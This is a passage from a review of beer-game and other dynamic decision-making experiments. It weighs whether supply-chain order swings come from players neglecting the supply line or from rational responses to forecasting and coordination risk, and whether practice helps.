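Even so, demand is at best a partial explanation. If the Grizzly factory had passed on the distributor's orders unchanged, its own orders would have risen by 16 cases instead of 46. Some of the swing in the distributor's orders was also a delayed result of the factory's own late deliveries. When a factory runs out of beer, the distributor waits longer, sees his stock fall further and may order still more. Once the factory ships its backlog, the distributor has too much beer and stops ordering.

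The retailers saw customer demand directly, because they turned over the cards themselves. Customers ordered eight cases week after week, yet the retailers' own orders peaked at 15 on average. Part of the excess was unavoidable catching up, and part was a response to wholesalers who had run out. But the retailers also went from a backlog of 25 cases to a stock of 20, which customer demand cannot explain.

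The game's official lesson is that "structure produces behavior", which gives players another excuse. According to Martinez-Moyano, the management writer Peter Senge warned that people may conclude that nothing was their fault. The Suds factory is a good counterexample. The delays and rules make overordering tempting, but some players resist.

### Bad bookkeeping and a one-dollar stake

Sterman discarded 37 of 48 games, which would bias the results if teams that kept careless books also played badly. He found that the games with the largest swings and highest costs tended to contain slightly more accounting errors, so the selection would have made the players look better than they were.

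A later set of games supports him. Turner, Goodman and colleagues, in *Lessons from a long-term Beer Game dataset played by natural resource managers*, analyzed 64 teams, mostly ranch and conservation managers along with some students. They used a computer model to recalculate costs from the recorded orders and removed 20 teams whose own totals did not match. The removed teams came from all parts of the ranking, with three in the top quarter and three in the bottom quarter. The remaining teams' costs averaged more than 23 times Sterman's benchmark. Bookkeeping errors do not seem to have caused the poor results, although both studies relied on paper records. Turner and colleagues note that researchers now expect a computer version.

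The stakes were also small. Each player risked $1 for a chance to win about $4, and a team deep in backlog by week 20 had little chance of winning. Sterman thought his players were highly motivated, and he cites other experiments in which larger rewards did not improve decisions and sometimes made them worse. Economists, however, now usually pay participants in proportion to their results.

Low stakes could have lowered β even if players understood the delays, because keeping track of the supply line takes effort and some players may not have bothered for a dollar. If low stakes had only made players inattentive, their orders would probably have been erratic, but erratic orders accounted for little of the cost.

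### From a low β to a mistake in thinking

The estimate of β describes a player's orders, not necessarily her reasoning, partly because of the rule Sterman fitted. The rule gives each player a single target for the whole game, on the grounds that players could not tell how long their current delay was. But a sensible target would change with demand. Four cases a week require 16 cases on order and eight a week require 32, so a retailer who understands the delay should want a larger supply line after week 5.

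A player who counts every case in transit but raises her target in this way keeps ordering while her supply line grows. Fitting a rule with a fixed target would make this look like neglect of the supply line and give her too low a β. The distortion could be greater farther up the chain, where incoming orders rise far above eight. Such a player can still end up with too much beer if she mistakes a temporary surge for lasting demand, but then her error is one of forecasting, as many players believed. Sterman's estimates do not show how much of the gap between 0.34 and 1 is due to rising targets.

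Other evidence suggests that the misunderstanding is real. According to Sterman, people in many similar experiments neglected the supply line even though the experimenters displayed it prominently. He also describes a paper-and-pencil test that he and Linda Booth Sweeney created, with no partners or hidden demand. In the test, a firm's orders rise by 10 percent, production takes four weeks to respond, and the firm wants to restore its stock to the old level. Participants sketch production over time. Production must exceed orders for a while to replace the stock lost during the delay, but only 44 percent of 225 graduate students at MIT's management school drew this.

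These students evidently misunderstood how stocks accumulate, but most of them drew too little production, whereas players of the beer game ordered too much. The test therefore makes it plausible that the players misunderstood accumulation too, but it does not show that this misunderstanding causes overordering.

A player might also remember every case on order and still discount it, because she distrusts her supplier or her partners.

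## Is it a mistake or a sensible response to others?

Players in the beer game can have good reasons to order extra, such as distrust of their partners. If these reasons explain the swings in the game, the players are less confused than Sterman thought. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) made the best-known case for this view in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, where they proved that the bullwhip effect can arise even when managers make no mistakes.

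### Four good reasons to amplify orders

Lee and colleagues first model a retailer under four conditions: her past sales don't improve her forecast of future sales; her supplier never runs out and always takes the same time to deliver; placing an order costs nothing; and the price never changes. Her best policy is to keep a fixed inventory target and order exactly what she has just sold, so her orders vary no more than her sales. When they drop these conditions one at a time, her orders vary more than her sales in each case.

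Forecasting matters when brisk sales this week make brisk sales next week more likely. The retailer then has to replace what she sold and also raise her target, because she expects to sell more while she waits for deliveries. In the model, demand follows D(t) = d + ρD(t−1) + u(t), where d is a constant, u is random and ρ measures how strongly sales carry over from one week to the next. For ρ between 0 and 1, the result amounts to

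variance of orders / variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(ν+1))(1 − ρ^(ν+2)) / (1 − ρ)

where ν is the delivery delay in weeks. With ρ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.75 without any delay and about 2.8 with a delay of three weeks.

This retailer counts every unit on order, so her β is 1 and only her target moves. Sterman's fixed-target rule could underestimate β for a player like her. The same reasoning can make orders overshoot and then undershoot farther up the chain. Suppose that ρ is 0.5, the delay is three weeks, and customers' orders jump permanently from 4 to 8. The retailer orders 11.75 once and 8 from then on. If the wholesaler reads the retailer's orders in the same way, he orders 19, then about 4.5, and then 8, although both players count all the beer in transit.

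Shortages also give retailers a reason to exaggerate their orders. A supplier who cannot fill all orders may ration stock in proportion to order size, so a retailer who expects to receive half of her order benefits from ordering more than she needs. Lee and colleagues show that all retailers do this in equilibrium, where each makes the best choice given what the others order. The extra orders vanish once the shortage ends. This happened to Hewlett-Packard with a laser printer it had rationed, according to *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, an article the same three researchers wrote for managers.

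Retailers also place larger, less frequent orders, because paperwork and half-empty trucks cost money. Five shops might each sell an average of 4 units a day, with a variance of 4, and order once every five days. Their combined daily sales would have a variance of 20. The variance of the supplier's daily orders would also be 20 if each shop ordered on a different day, but 340 if the shops chose their days at random and 1,620 if they all ordered on the same day.

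Finally, a retailer whose supplier runs occasional discounts should stock up while the price is low and buy little afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' example, she fills her stock to 100 units at the low price but only to 30 at the high one. Her orders therefore jump and then stop for a while, even if her customers buy steadily.

Of the four causes, only forecasting is present in the beer game. Players don't know what customers will order, so they have good reason to revise their forecasts. Lee and colleagues propose this as an alternative explanation of Sterman's results, but from their own experience with the game, they agree with him that players' disregard for orders in transit is part of what happens.

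The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers are behaving rationally, training them will not help much, and Lee and colleagues recommend changing what managers respond to. For example, a retailer can share sales data with her supplier, and a supplier can ration scarce goods by past sales instead of current orders. Sterman illustrates the difference with drivers who line up for gasoline during a shortage. If they have calculated that they are better off filling up now, a limit on purchases should shorten the line. If they are panicking, they may take the limit as proof that the shortage is real, and the line may grow.

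### When everyone knows the demand

Croson and Donohue tested the forecasting explanation by telling players the distribution of customer demand. Customers ordered between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely regardless of earlier orders, and the experimenters left this information on the board throughout. Last week's sales therefore could not help predict next week's, and in theory players should simply pass on the orders they receive. The players were 44 business undergraduates in 11 teams, who played on computers for 48 weeks and earned $5 plus up to $20 depending on their team's costs.

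Croson and Donohue found instead that the variance of orders rose from one position to the next up the chain in 27 of 33 cases. They then ran the game with another 44 students, who could also see a chart of the stock at all four positions in their team.

| Average variance of orders | Stocks hidden | Stocks shown |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 |
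| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 |

Customer demand of this kind has a variance of about 6.7. (Croson and Donohue use 5.33, which would be right if customers could also order fractions of a case.) The chart helped distributors and factories a lot but made little difference to retailers and wholesalers. Croson and Donohue think that players far from the customers used the chart to anticipate large orders.

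The chart did not make players pay more attention to their supply line. To measure this, Croson and Donohue estimated separate weights for the stock, incoming orders, incoming shipments and the supply line, without assuming a particular forecasting method. When stocks were hidden, an extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases on average, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03, which corresponds to a β of about 0.13. All 44 of these players gave the supply line less weight than the stock, and so did 42 of the 44 who saw the chart.

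For 18 of the 44 players in the first group, the estimated weight on the supply line has the wrong sign, meaning that, other things equal, they ordered more when more was already on the way. Forgetting the supply line should produce a weight of zero. Many of the 18 estimates are close to zero and may be noise, but some of these players may have been deliberately building up a reserve.

The players could have had a reason for their decisions, because demand was still random from week to week and no player could tell what the other three would do.

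### Four cases a week

Croson and colleagues removed every reason to forecast customer demand. Customers ordered four cases every week, and the experimenters announced this publicly and displayed it on every screen. All players passed a quiz on the rules, including the constant demand. The game began with no stock, no backlog and four cases at each step of the delay, so a team that ordered four cases every week would pay nothing.

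The 160 players, nearly all undergraduates, took part in four experiments with 40 players each:

- In the *baseline*, they had only the information above.
- In the second experiment, the experimenters also announced the best rule. Each player should order just enough to bring stock and outstanding orders together to 16 cases, or 12 for the factory.
- In the third, they announced the rule and gave each person three computer partners that followed it.
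- In the fourth, they announced no rule, but every position started with 12 cases in stock.

| | Baseline | Rule announced | Computer partners | Spare stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median spread of orders | 15.7 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Median α | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Median β | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Players with an estimate of β | 30 | 39 | 26 | 27 |
| Median width of the 95% interval for β | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
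| Estimates of β significantly below 1 | 80% | 82% | 96% | 63% |

The spread is the standard deviation of a player's weekly orders. Croson and colleagues took the median for each position and averaged the four medians. All figures exclude a few extreme teams and players.

In the baseline condition, no team stayed close to four cases a week. Factories' highest weekly orders averaged 215 cases, and one factory ordered 500. Orders again became more variable from one position to the next in 79 percent of comparisons. None of the four reasons that Lee and colleagues give can account for this, because everyone knew exactly what customers would buy.

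Nobody sends erratic orders to people with computer partners. In the baseline, this was true only of retailers, so the figure of 1.7 should be compared with their median spread of 3.9. People with computer partners varied their orders less than half as much as those retailers.

Spare stock cut the median team cost from $9,151 in the baseline to $1,890. Holding the 12 cases at each of the four positions for 48 weeks would cost $1,152, so most of the remaining cost could be the cost of the reserve. The result depends on the game's prices, since a backlog costs twice as much as stock. A firm with perishable goods might find such a reserve too expensive.

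### What distrust explains

Croson and colleagues attribute part of the swings to *coordination risk*, which arises because players cannot be sure which decision rules their partners follow. A player may know that ordering four cases is best but still want a reserve because she expects a teammate to get it wrong. In the baseline she has no stock, so she can build a reserve only by ordering extra, which immediately pushes her supplier into backlog. The supplier sees an unexpected order and a shortage, and he overreacts if he neglects his own supply line.

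Spare stock can interrupt this sequence, and Croson and colleagues call stock held for this purpose *coordination stock*. It protects against partners' decisions, unlike ordinary safety stock, which is held in case of surprises from customers or deliveries.

The players' comments fit this account. Several wrote that they wanted something extra in case a teammate behaved unpredictably, and one factory player complained that orders "would jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4". Coordination risk can also amplify orders even without supply-line neglect. Croson and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Xuanming Su in which orders arrive immediately, so there is no supply line to neglect, but imperfectly rational managers still produce the bullwhip effect.

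The experiments are weaker evidence for coordination risk than the falling spreads suggest. Announcing the best rule assures each player that her partners know it, but also tells her what to do. The experiments had no group in which each player learned the rule privately, so they can't separate these two effects. Much of the improvement from 15.7 to 5.4 may therefore have come from simply telling players what to do.

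The comparison between the second and third experiments is cleaner because players knew the rule in both but could be certain about their partners only in the third. Retailers in the second experiment had a median spread of 2.5, compared with 1.7 for people in the third, who had computer partners, but this difference is not statistically significant.

First moves are even harder to explain as distrust. In the baseline, 72 percent of players ordered something other than four cases before anything had changed in their stock, deliveries or incoming orders. About three quarters of them did so in the first week, and about three quarters ordered more than four. This apparent hedging against unreliable partners was nearly as common, at 69 percent, when the partners were computers that the experimenters had publicly guaranteed would follow the best rule. Some players may have been curious or bored,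 or may not have believed the guarantee. Croson and colleagues speculate that an unconscious fear of others' mistakes survives such assurances, but they have not tested this.

Reassured players did better even though they still departed from the best order and still neglected the supply line. The remaining candidate explanation is the strength of their corrections, α, whose median fell from 0.47 in the baseline to between 0.24 and 0.28 in the other experiments. Croson and colleagues compare this to driving, where someone who follows closely has to brake hard when the car ahead slows down, while someone with more room can ease off the gas.

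The evidence for calmer corrections is suggestive at best. None of the three differences in α is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The effect also seems too small to explain the fall in costs. When Croson and colleagues simulated a team with the baseline's median values, it cost $1,650, and lowering α to 0.28 cut this by 19 percent, to $1,332. Real teams' median cost fell by 63 percent between the same two experiments, from $9,151 to $3,396. A simulated team of four median players evidently leaves out much of what made real teams' costs so high, perhaps because one player who orders erratically can greatly raise the whole team's cost.

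### How solid is the low β?

Croson and colleagues conclude that supply-line underweighting persists in all four experiments. This challenges the rival view more strongly than the swings do, because a person whose partners are guaranteed to play perfectly has no strategic reason to ignore what she has ordered. However, β is hardest to estimate in this case.

Researchers can estimate how a participant responds to her supply line only if it changes. With computer partners and constant demand, it changes only if she orders something other than four cases. Nine of the 40 people in the third experiment always ordered four, so they have no β estimate. The median β of 0.14 describes only people who departed from the best policy, so it is a poor guide to the whole group. The nine may have fully understood the supply line, or they may just have noticed that four was a safe order.

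The estimates for the other players are rough, with a median 95 percent interval 0.50 wide in this experiment, although β can lie only between 0 and 1. Even so, 96 percent of the estimates are significantly below 1. If all nine perfect players were given a β of 1, the group's median would be higher than 0.14 but still below 1. So most people who made errors did underweight the supply line, but exactly how much is uncertain.

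It is also uncertain whether the treatments changed β. None raised it significantly, and Croson and colleagues find no evidence that announcing the rule or guaranteeing the partners' behavior helps. But with only about 30 imprecise estimates per experiment, each could easily have missed a real improvement. When players had spare stock, the median β was three times as high as in the baseline, and more than a third of the players had estimates not significantly below 1.

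The known demand helps answer the objection that a rising target can look like neglect. Customers here never buy more, yet β is even lower than in Sterman's original game. Players might still raise their targets for fear of a shortage, so Croson and colleagues also fitted a rule in which the target can grow with incoming orders and late deliveries. It described about 80 percent of players no better than the simple rule, and the other 20 percent seemed to hoard.

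Some hoarders placed extremely large orders. On one baseline team, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases a week, but the wholesaler once ordered 30,000. The simple rule explained less than 5 percent of the variation in his orders, while the rule with a moving target explained more than 70 percent.

This team is one of those missing from the table. Croson and colleagues removed two of the ten baseline teams and three of the ten with spare stock, along with several people who had computer partners, because their orders varied far more than others' did. The removal makes the experiments look more alike, so it does not create the main findings. With everyone included, the median cost falls from $13,105 in the baseline to $2,840 with spare stock, although the evidence for a difference is weaker (p = 0.09). But the removal hides the three extreme teams out of ten, which suggest that spare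 stock calms typical players without preventing an occasional panic. A single β captures little about how people who panic behave.

### Could a low β be good strategy?

The best wholesaler in Edali and Yasarcan's simulations nearly ignored the supply line and corrected very gently. The players' low β could therefore be a sensible adaptation to bad partners, or at least a harmless habit.

Croson and colleagues' data allow a test of this idea. They calculated the best α for each value of β in the game with spare stock, assuming that all four positions use the same values, and found that the best α falls as β falls. Players who ignored the supply line on purpose, or who had learned to compensate for ignoring it, should therefore have made smaller corrections than those who counted it. But α and β were not significantly correlated, either in the game with spare stock (0.25) or in the other three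 experiments combined (0.16). In the baseline, the typical player ignored the supply line about as much as the simulated wholesaler but corrected about five times as strongly.

*Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains* (Oliva and Goncalves, 2005) reports a different kind of caution in an earlier beer game experiment. Players ignored the supply line, but they limited the size of their corrections and aimed for more stock than they needed. This policy is steadier than Sterman's rule, which doubles the correction when the gap doubles. It kept a player's own costs low and passed higher costs up the chain. Oliva and Goncalves call it "satisficing", meaning good enough given the information players had, but they do not consider neglect of the supply line fully rational.

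### Later evidence on backlogs, costs and professionals

*Do Managers Overreact When in Backlog?*, a beer game experiment published in 2022, tested the common belief that people order most aggressively during a shortage. It found instead that players in backlog corrected less aggressively and became insensitive to the backlog's size, a pattern known as scope neglect. The experimenters suggest that these players react emotionally instead of calculating. Their statistical method estimates all players' rules together, which avoids several drawbacks of fitting each player separately.

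This finding fits poorly with the tailgating comparison, which implies that people react more strongly when they are close to a backlog. It also complicates the estimates of α. If a player responds differently to surpluses and shortages, a single estimate averages the two responses and depends on how long she spent in each situation. The finding does not support the view that players are responding sensibly, since a large backlog calls for a larger order than a small one until enough beer is on the way.

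*Unraveling Behavioral Ordering*, also from 2022, separates the two explanations. When a supplier's incoming orders rise, part of the increase in his own orders is rational, and the study uses three ordering models to isolate the part that isn't. It then simulates what these errors cost. In all three models, a wholesaler, distributor or factory that orders badly mainly raises its own costs, but a retailer's errors cost the rest of the chain relatively more. A factory player who receives erratic orders may thus be right to blame someone downstream, even if the customers did nothing unusual.

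Most of this evidence comes from students. Yang, Lin and colleagues reviewed 53 studies in *The behavioural causes of bullwhip effect in supply chains* (2021), and 35 of the 39 studies with human players included students. Of the seven studies that compared students with professionals, five found similar results and two found that managers did better. Yang and colleagues caution that the groups may perform alike because both are new to the game.

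Croson and Donohue ran one of the seven, a small, informal trial with five teams of logistics managers, many of whom already knew the game. They had to discard one team because its distributor and factory had secretly cooperated, though it still finished last. In the other four teams, variance grew less up the chain than it did among students, but 15 of the 16 managers still gave the supply line less weight than the stock.

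Having partners makes all these results harder to interpret, even when a computer plays the partners. But Croson and colleagues point out that experimenters have found the same neglect in single-player tasks, where distrust of partners cannot explain it.

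## One-person experiments that vary the delay

When one person plays against a computer, the experimenter can show the player everything that is happening. Sterman did this in his second 1989 experiment, and most players still produced large swings.

### The capital-investment game

Each player ran the industry that makes capital goods, such as machines. This industry sells to the makers of consumer goods, but it also supplies itself, because it needs machines to build machines. At the start it can produce 500 units per two-year period. The makers of consumer goods order 450 units, and the industry orders 50 for itself to replace the tenth of its capital that wears out. In the third period, the makers of consumer goods raise their orders to 500 without warning and keep them there.

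The player's only decision each period is how much capital to order for her own industry. Her score is the average gap between the production her customers want, including unfilled orders, and the production she has capacity for. Shortage and excess count equally, and a lower score is better. The screen shows every quantity in the game, including the supply line, and she can view a graph of the game so far. She can take as long as she likes. The only thing she doesn't know is what the makers of consumer goods will order next.

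Sterman's 49 players included professional economists, several company presidents, and MIT students, many of whom had studied economics or control theory. The best possible score is 19, and a perfect player restores the industry's balance five periods after the increase. The players averaged 591. Without one extreme game, the average is 432, about 23 times the best possible score. Only four players restored the balance within the game's 36 periods.

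A typical player ordered 150 units when demand rose and was ordering 500 three periods later. By year 12, the industry would have needed to produce 1,590 units per period to meet all demand. When the new capacity arrived, the backlog disappeared and demand collapsed. The player stopped ordering, but earlier orders kept arriving and capacity climbed past 1,600 units, almost three times what the industry needed. The surplus took 24 years to wear out. The player then let capacity fall too far, which started a second swing about as large as the first. Across all players, a full swing took 46 years on average.

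### Chasing one's own orders

The delay in this game is at most one period when the industry has enough capacity to fill all outstanding orders. The players made the delay longer themselves. At the worst point of an average game, the industry could fill only about half of its outstanding orders, which doubles the delivery time. The players' orders also added to the demand they were trying to meet. Many were confused when ordering more capacity seemed to make the shortage worse, and shocked when demand dropped just as they had caught up with it.

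Sterman again fitted his ordering rule to the players' decisions, this time with a target that rises and falls with demand, so that a rising target wouldn't be mistaken for neglect of the supply line. The rule explained 85 percent of the variation in orders, and the average α was 0.55. For 27 of the 49 players, the estimated response to the supply line was zero or not statistically significant. Some of these estimates may be imprecise, so Sterman's conclusion that the majority ignored the supply line completely is a little too strong.

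He then simulated the average player in a version of the game where the player's orders affected neither demand nor delivery times. The industry quickly returned to balance without oscillating. A small firm, whose orders are too few to affect its market, could therefore safely order the way these players did.

The game's rules are simple enough that we can calculate how some other policies would have done, assuming that a shortage holds up all customers' orders in the same proportion. The table shows three such calculations alongside Sterman's results.

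| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 19 |
| Aim for 600 units of capacity, counting orders (calculated) | about 59 |
| Aim for 600 units of capacity, ignoring orders (calculated) | about 67 |
| Best of the 49 players | 78 |
| Average player | 591 |
| Do nothing, and keep ordering 50 units (calculated) | about 1,600 |

The average player did much better than someone who does nothing. But a player who aimed for 600 units of capacity would have beaten everyone, even if she had ignored the supply line and tried to close the whole gap in every period. The industry needs 556 units to make 500 for its customers and replace a tenth of its own capacity, so 600 leaves some room to clear the backlog. Setting such a target takes some hindsight because demand could have risen again, though it soon became clear that the makers of consumer goods would keep ordering 500.

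The most damaging mistake in this game was probably letting the target follow a demand that included the player's own orders. Neglecting the supply line made things worse. Players who corrected more gently and gave the supply line more weight scored clearly better, and together these two habits explain 43 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the score.

One player's second swing shows the mistake in isolation. He had waited almost 40 years for a huge surplus to wear out, and by year 58 his capacity was down to 570 units, while customers were ordering 500. He ordered 60 units to replace what was about to wear out. His order raised demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, and the new shortage set off another boom.

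### Delayed side effects and delayed production

In the investment game, the player's orders change both the delay and the demand, so the game cannot show how much harm the delay does by itself. Diehl varied the two separately in an inventory game. His players adjusted production for 30 periods while sales drifted at random. Production went straight into the inventory, but it also affected sales. Depending on the round, each extra unit produced raised or lowered sales by 0.3 or 0.6 units, or had no effect on them. Any effect came immediately or after two or four periods. Diehl told the players about these conditions before each round.

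He scored each round by dividing the lowest possible cost by the player's cost, so a perfect player would score 1. The average score was 0.70 without a side effect, 0.61 with a weak one and 0.48 with a strong one. The length of the delay made almost no difference. The average was 0.55 when the side effect was immediate, 0.55 when it came after two periods and 0.53 after four.

Only nine students finished the experiment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of delay. Another reason for the result is that Diehl delayed only the side effect. A player who raised production still saw the goods arrive at once and could correct any error in the next period. Diehl and Sterman returned to the subject in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), and a later review includes their experiment among those in which longer delays and stronger feedback both hurt performance.

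*Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity* (Özgün and Barlas, 2012) describes an experiment that delayed the effect of the player's main decision. The 24 players, all engineering students, managed a stock of T-shirts that began 50 units above or below a target of 200. Daily sales varied randomly around a constant average that the players had to discover. In the simple version, production followed the player's decision immediately. Each student then played eight rounds with one complication. For one group, production responded 2 to 11 days late. For another, a larger stock led to higher sales, which led to more production. For the third, production responded unevenly to the player's decisions.

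Only the delay worsened performance compared with the simple version, and longer delays worsened it more. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because nobody can correct a stock before production responds. Özgün and Barlas therefore calculated the smallest possible deviation for each delay and subtracted it from the players' results. Players also did worse when the delayed production arrived all at once than when it arrived gradually. This agrees with Mutallip and Yasarcan's simulations, in which spreading out deliveries made swings less likely to grow.

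These results are hard to compare with Diehl's, which look like the opposite, because the two games put the delay and the feedback in different places. In the T-shirt game, the feedback faded as the stock approached its target, so it was weakest where players were trying to keep the stock. They also knew only that there was a delay, while Diehl told his players how long it was. With eight people per group, the failure to find an effect of feedback is weak evidence that there was none.

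However, telling people about a delay may not help them much. In a 1992 experiment by Heineken and colleagues, people controlled a simulated temperature over 1,200 steps. Their control worsened as the delay grew, and those who knew about the delay in advance did no better than the rest. Even with the longest delay, people eventually managed to control the temperature.

The players in the T-shirt game did notice that it was hard. They rated the difficulty of each round from 1 to 9, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with their deviations from the target.

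Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, consider a different explanation for poor results in such games. Earlier experiments often showed the results as tables of numbers, which may overload people and make it harder to picture what the system is doing. The format could explain some failures, but probably not those in the investment game, where players had colored diagrams and a graph of the whole history, or in the T-shirt game, which plotted the stock against its target.

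### Sending too many fire crews

Brehmer's fire chiefs seemed to allow for travel times, but not for slow starts or late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done*, suggest that this is because players can watch the crews travel on the screen but have to infer the other delays. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, since Sterman's players could see their supply line too.

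Brehmer and Nählinder therefore checked whether the fire chiefs had allowed for the travel time. Ten students fought 28 fires with eight crews. Some fires broke out next to the base, where a single crew could put them out. Others broke out farther away and required four crews, because they would have spread to four map squares by the time anyone arrived.

The students sent 4.2 crews to the distant fires on average, which is about right. But they also sent 3.2 crews to the nearby fires, where one was enough. They made some distinction between the two, but mostly sent a lot of crews to both.

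The students also worked around the problem by moving almost all their crews into the forest in the 40 seconds before each fire started, so that some crew would be close wherever the fire broke out. They still lost 5.7 squares to each distant fire, while four well-placed crews starting from the base would have lost only four. In a second experiment, 40 other students had to keep their crews at the base until the fire started. Unlike the first group, they did not send different numbers of crews to the two kinds of fire.

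Brehmer and Nählinder see this as a sign that people handle delays with rules of thumb and never learn the delays themselves. If so, the fire chief and the factory player in the beer game may both be responding to trouble quickly and with more than they need. This suits fires, because a fire that gets too few crews keeps growing, while surplus crews cost some money but can go home afterwards. In the beer game, however, surplus beer stays in the warehouse, and the player then reacts to it as strongly as she did to the shortage.

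### Why quick results protect crude rules

By the early 1980s, laboratory studies of single decisions had given people a reputation for poor judgment. Hogarth objected that outside the laboratory, judgment is a continuous process in which people adapt as they go. Someone who can act, look at the result and act again doesn't need an accurate first guess, so a rule that looks crude in a one-time test may work well in practice.

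Kleinmuntz (1985), in *Cognitive Heuristics and Feedback in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, studied this kind of situation with a simulated medical task. Computer models of simple decision rules diagnosed and treated patients, making repeated decisions with feedback, and he compared them with a benchmark from statistical decision theory. The setting suits Hogarth's argument because a doctor who starts with the wrong treatment can see that the patient is not improving and try another.

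This protection depends on how soon the result appears. Suppose someone always makes 1.5 times the correction needed (α = 1.5), and the stock is 8 units short. If each correction takes effect before the next decision, she orders 12 extra units and has a surplus of 4. Her next correction leaves her 2 short, and the one after that leaves a surplus of 1, so the stock approaches the target even though her rule is poor.

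With a delay of four periods, she orders 12 extra units four times before the first 12 arrive. The shortage of 8 turns into a surplus of 40, and the swings keep growing. Her judgment is the same as before, but she can no longer see the effect of one correction before making the next.

The loss can be severe in practice. Brehmer (1989), in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*, mentions industrial processes in which an operator may have to wait hours to see the effects of some actions. The wait would do little harm if the operator saw those effects before acting again.

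Players can lose the protection even when results come quickly. In the investment game, the first effect of ordering more capacity was a larger shortage, so a player who judged her order by what happened next would have concluded that she should have ordered more.

### Mistakes without any delay

Some of the errors in these games appear even when nothing is delayed. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave people a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the water level. In a similar task, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) showed participants a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute and asked when the store was fullest.

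The number of people in the store rises as long as more enter than leave, so it peaks when departures overtake arrivals. Many well-educated people instead pick the minute when most people enter, or when arrivals exceed departures by the widest margin. Cronin and colleagues attribute this to a habit of assuming that a stock, here the number of people inside, follows the same pattern as its flows, the arrivals and departures.

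If people misunderstand accumulation in general, their trouble with delays might be one example of it. The supply line is a stock, which orders fill and deliveries drain. Someone who can't work out how many people are in a store may not be able to work out how much beer is on its way either. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) lists stocks and flows separately from time delays among the concepts people need to master, but a task with a delay always involves both.

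The control experiments suggest that accumulation alone does limited harm. In the simple version of the T-shirt game, players managed a stock without knowing how much customers would buy, and they did better than with a delay. Diehl's players also did best when they had only an inventory to manage and no side effects. They could watch the stock and adjust, so they did not need to predict it.

A person asked to draw the course of a stock has to work it all out in her head, and if she misunderstands accumulation, she gets no feedback that would help her correct the drawing. A delay puts the player of a control game in a similar position, since she has to work out what her earlier orders will do before she can see their effects. Misunderstanding accumulation and facing a delay may therefore harm performance mostly in combination.

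This explanation works less well for the investment game. The game tracked the capital on order and showed players the exact amount, yet for most of them Sterman found no reliable sign that they used this figure. They might have ignored it or not known what to do with it. Either way, teaching them how stocks accumulate would probably not have been enough, because they also had to realize that part of the demand on the screen came from their own orders.

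## Does practice help when results come late?

Sterman's players played each of his two games only once, so their results may just show how beginners behave. In two later experiments, people played repeatedly, but the conclusions seem to contradict each other. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, concluded that experience did not reduce the harm done by strong feedback. Fu and Gonzalez (2006), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, concluded that people can learn to control such systems with enough practice. Players improved in both experiments, so the disagreement is mainly about what they learned.

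### Five product launches

In Paich and Sterman's game, the player launches a new product and manages it for ten simulated years. Each quarter she sets the price and a target for production capacity, which takes a year on average to adjust. Recent buyers recommend the product, so sales grow at an increasing rate until most potential customers own one. Sales then fall to replacement purchases, and a player who has built enough capacity for peak sales is left with idle factories.

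The player's own decisions can make the boom steeper. A low price brings customers in sooner, and extra capacity lets more people buy the product and recommend it. One student planned to grow with the market. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million units in quarter 12, but his capacity kept rising until quarter 18, when it reached 3.7 million and orders were at their lowest. His losses reached $475 million.

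The 122 players were mostly business students taking a class on system dynamics at MIT. Each played five scenarios, which differed in the strength of word of mouth and in how often owners replaced the product. They had ten days to play, with no time pressure within a game, and could earn bonus points for profit.

Paich and Sterman compared the players' profits with those of a simple rule. The rule projects the market's latest growth forward, builds enough capacity for half of the expected demand, corrects for any backlog, and sets prices by adding a fixed margin to costs. It is naive because it doesn't account for the market running out of new customers, yet it earned more than the players in 492 of 565 games.

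Practice raised the players' average profit from 13 percent of the rule's profit in the first game to 63 percent in the fifth. The statistical model in the same paper implies lower levels for the middle scenario, about −12 and 54 percent, but a similar improvement. However, Paich and Sterman found no sign that practice reduced the difference between the weak-feedback and strong-feedback scenarios. When word of mouth was weak and replacement frequent, players earned $605 million on average, against $922 million for the rule. When word of mouth was strong and replacement rare, they lost $121 million, while the rule earned $229 million.

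The experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in the harm, because profits varied so much that the typical unexplained deviation was larger than the rule's entire profit.

The players' decisions are better evidence of what they learned. In the first game, players raised their capacity targets by about 5 percent when demand was 10 percent higher, but by the fifth game they raised them by only about 3 percent. Over the same games, the capacity they seemed to have in mind before play began rose from about 300,000 units to nearly 900,000. They had learned how big the market usually gets, and they built for that size while paying less attention to what customers were ordering.

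Players hardly learned to look ahead. If the market has just grown by 10 percent, the simple rule raises its target by about another 32 percent, because new capacity takes a year to arrive. Players in their fifth game added about 1 percent. They became better at adjusting capacity to their backlog, but they never learned to raise prices when they couldn't fill their orders or to cut prices enough when their factories stood idle. One player quickly built capacity for about 2 million units and kept it there through quarter 30, although orders passed 5 million.

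Remembering the market's size helped because Paich and Sterman kept the number of potential customers the same in all five scenarios. That knowledge would be of little use to someone launching a different product.

### Twenty beer games

Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play the distributor in 20 beer games of 52 weeks each. A computer ran the other three positions and passed demand along unchanged, so the player had no erratic partners. Demand rose from 4 cases a week to 8, fell to 4 and then 2, and returned to 4. The dates of these changes shifted by up to two weeks from game to game.

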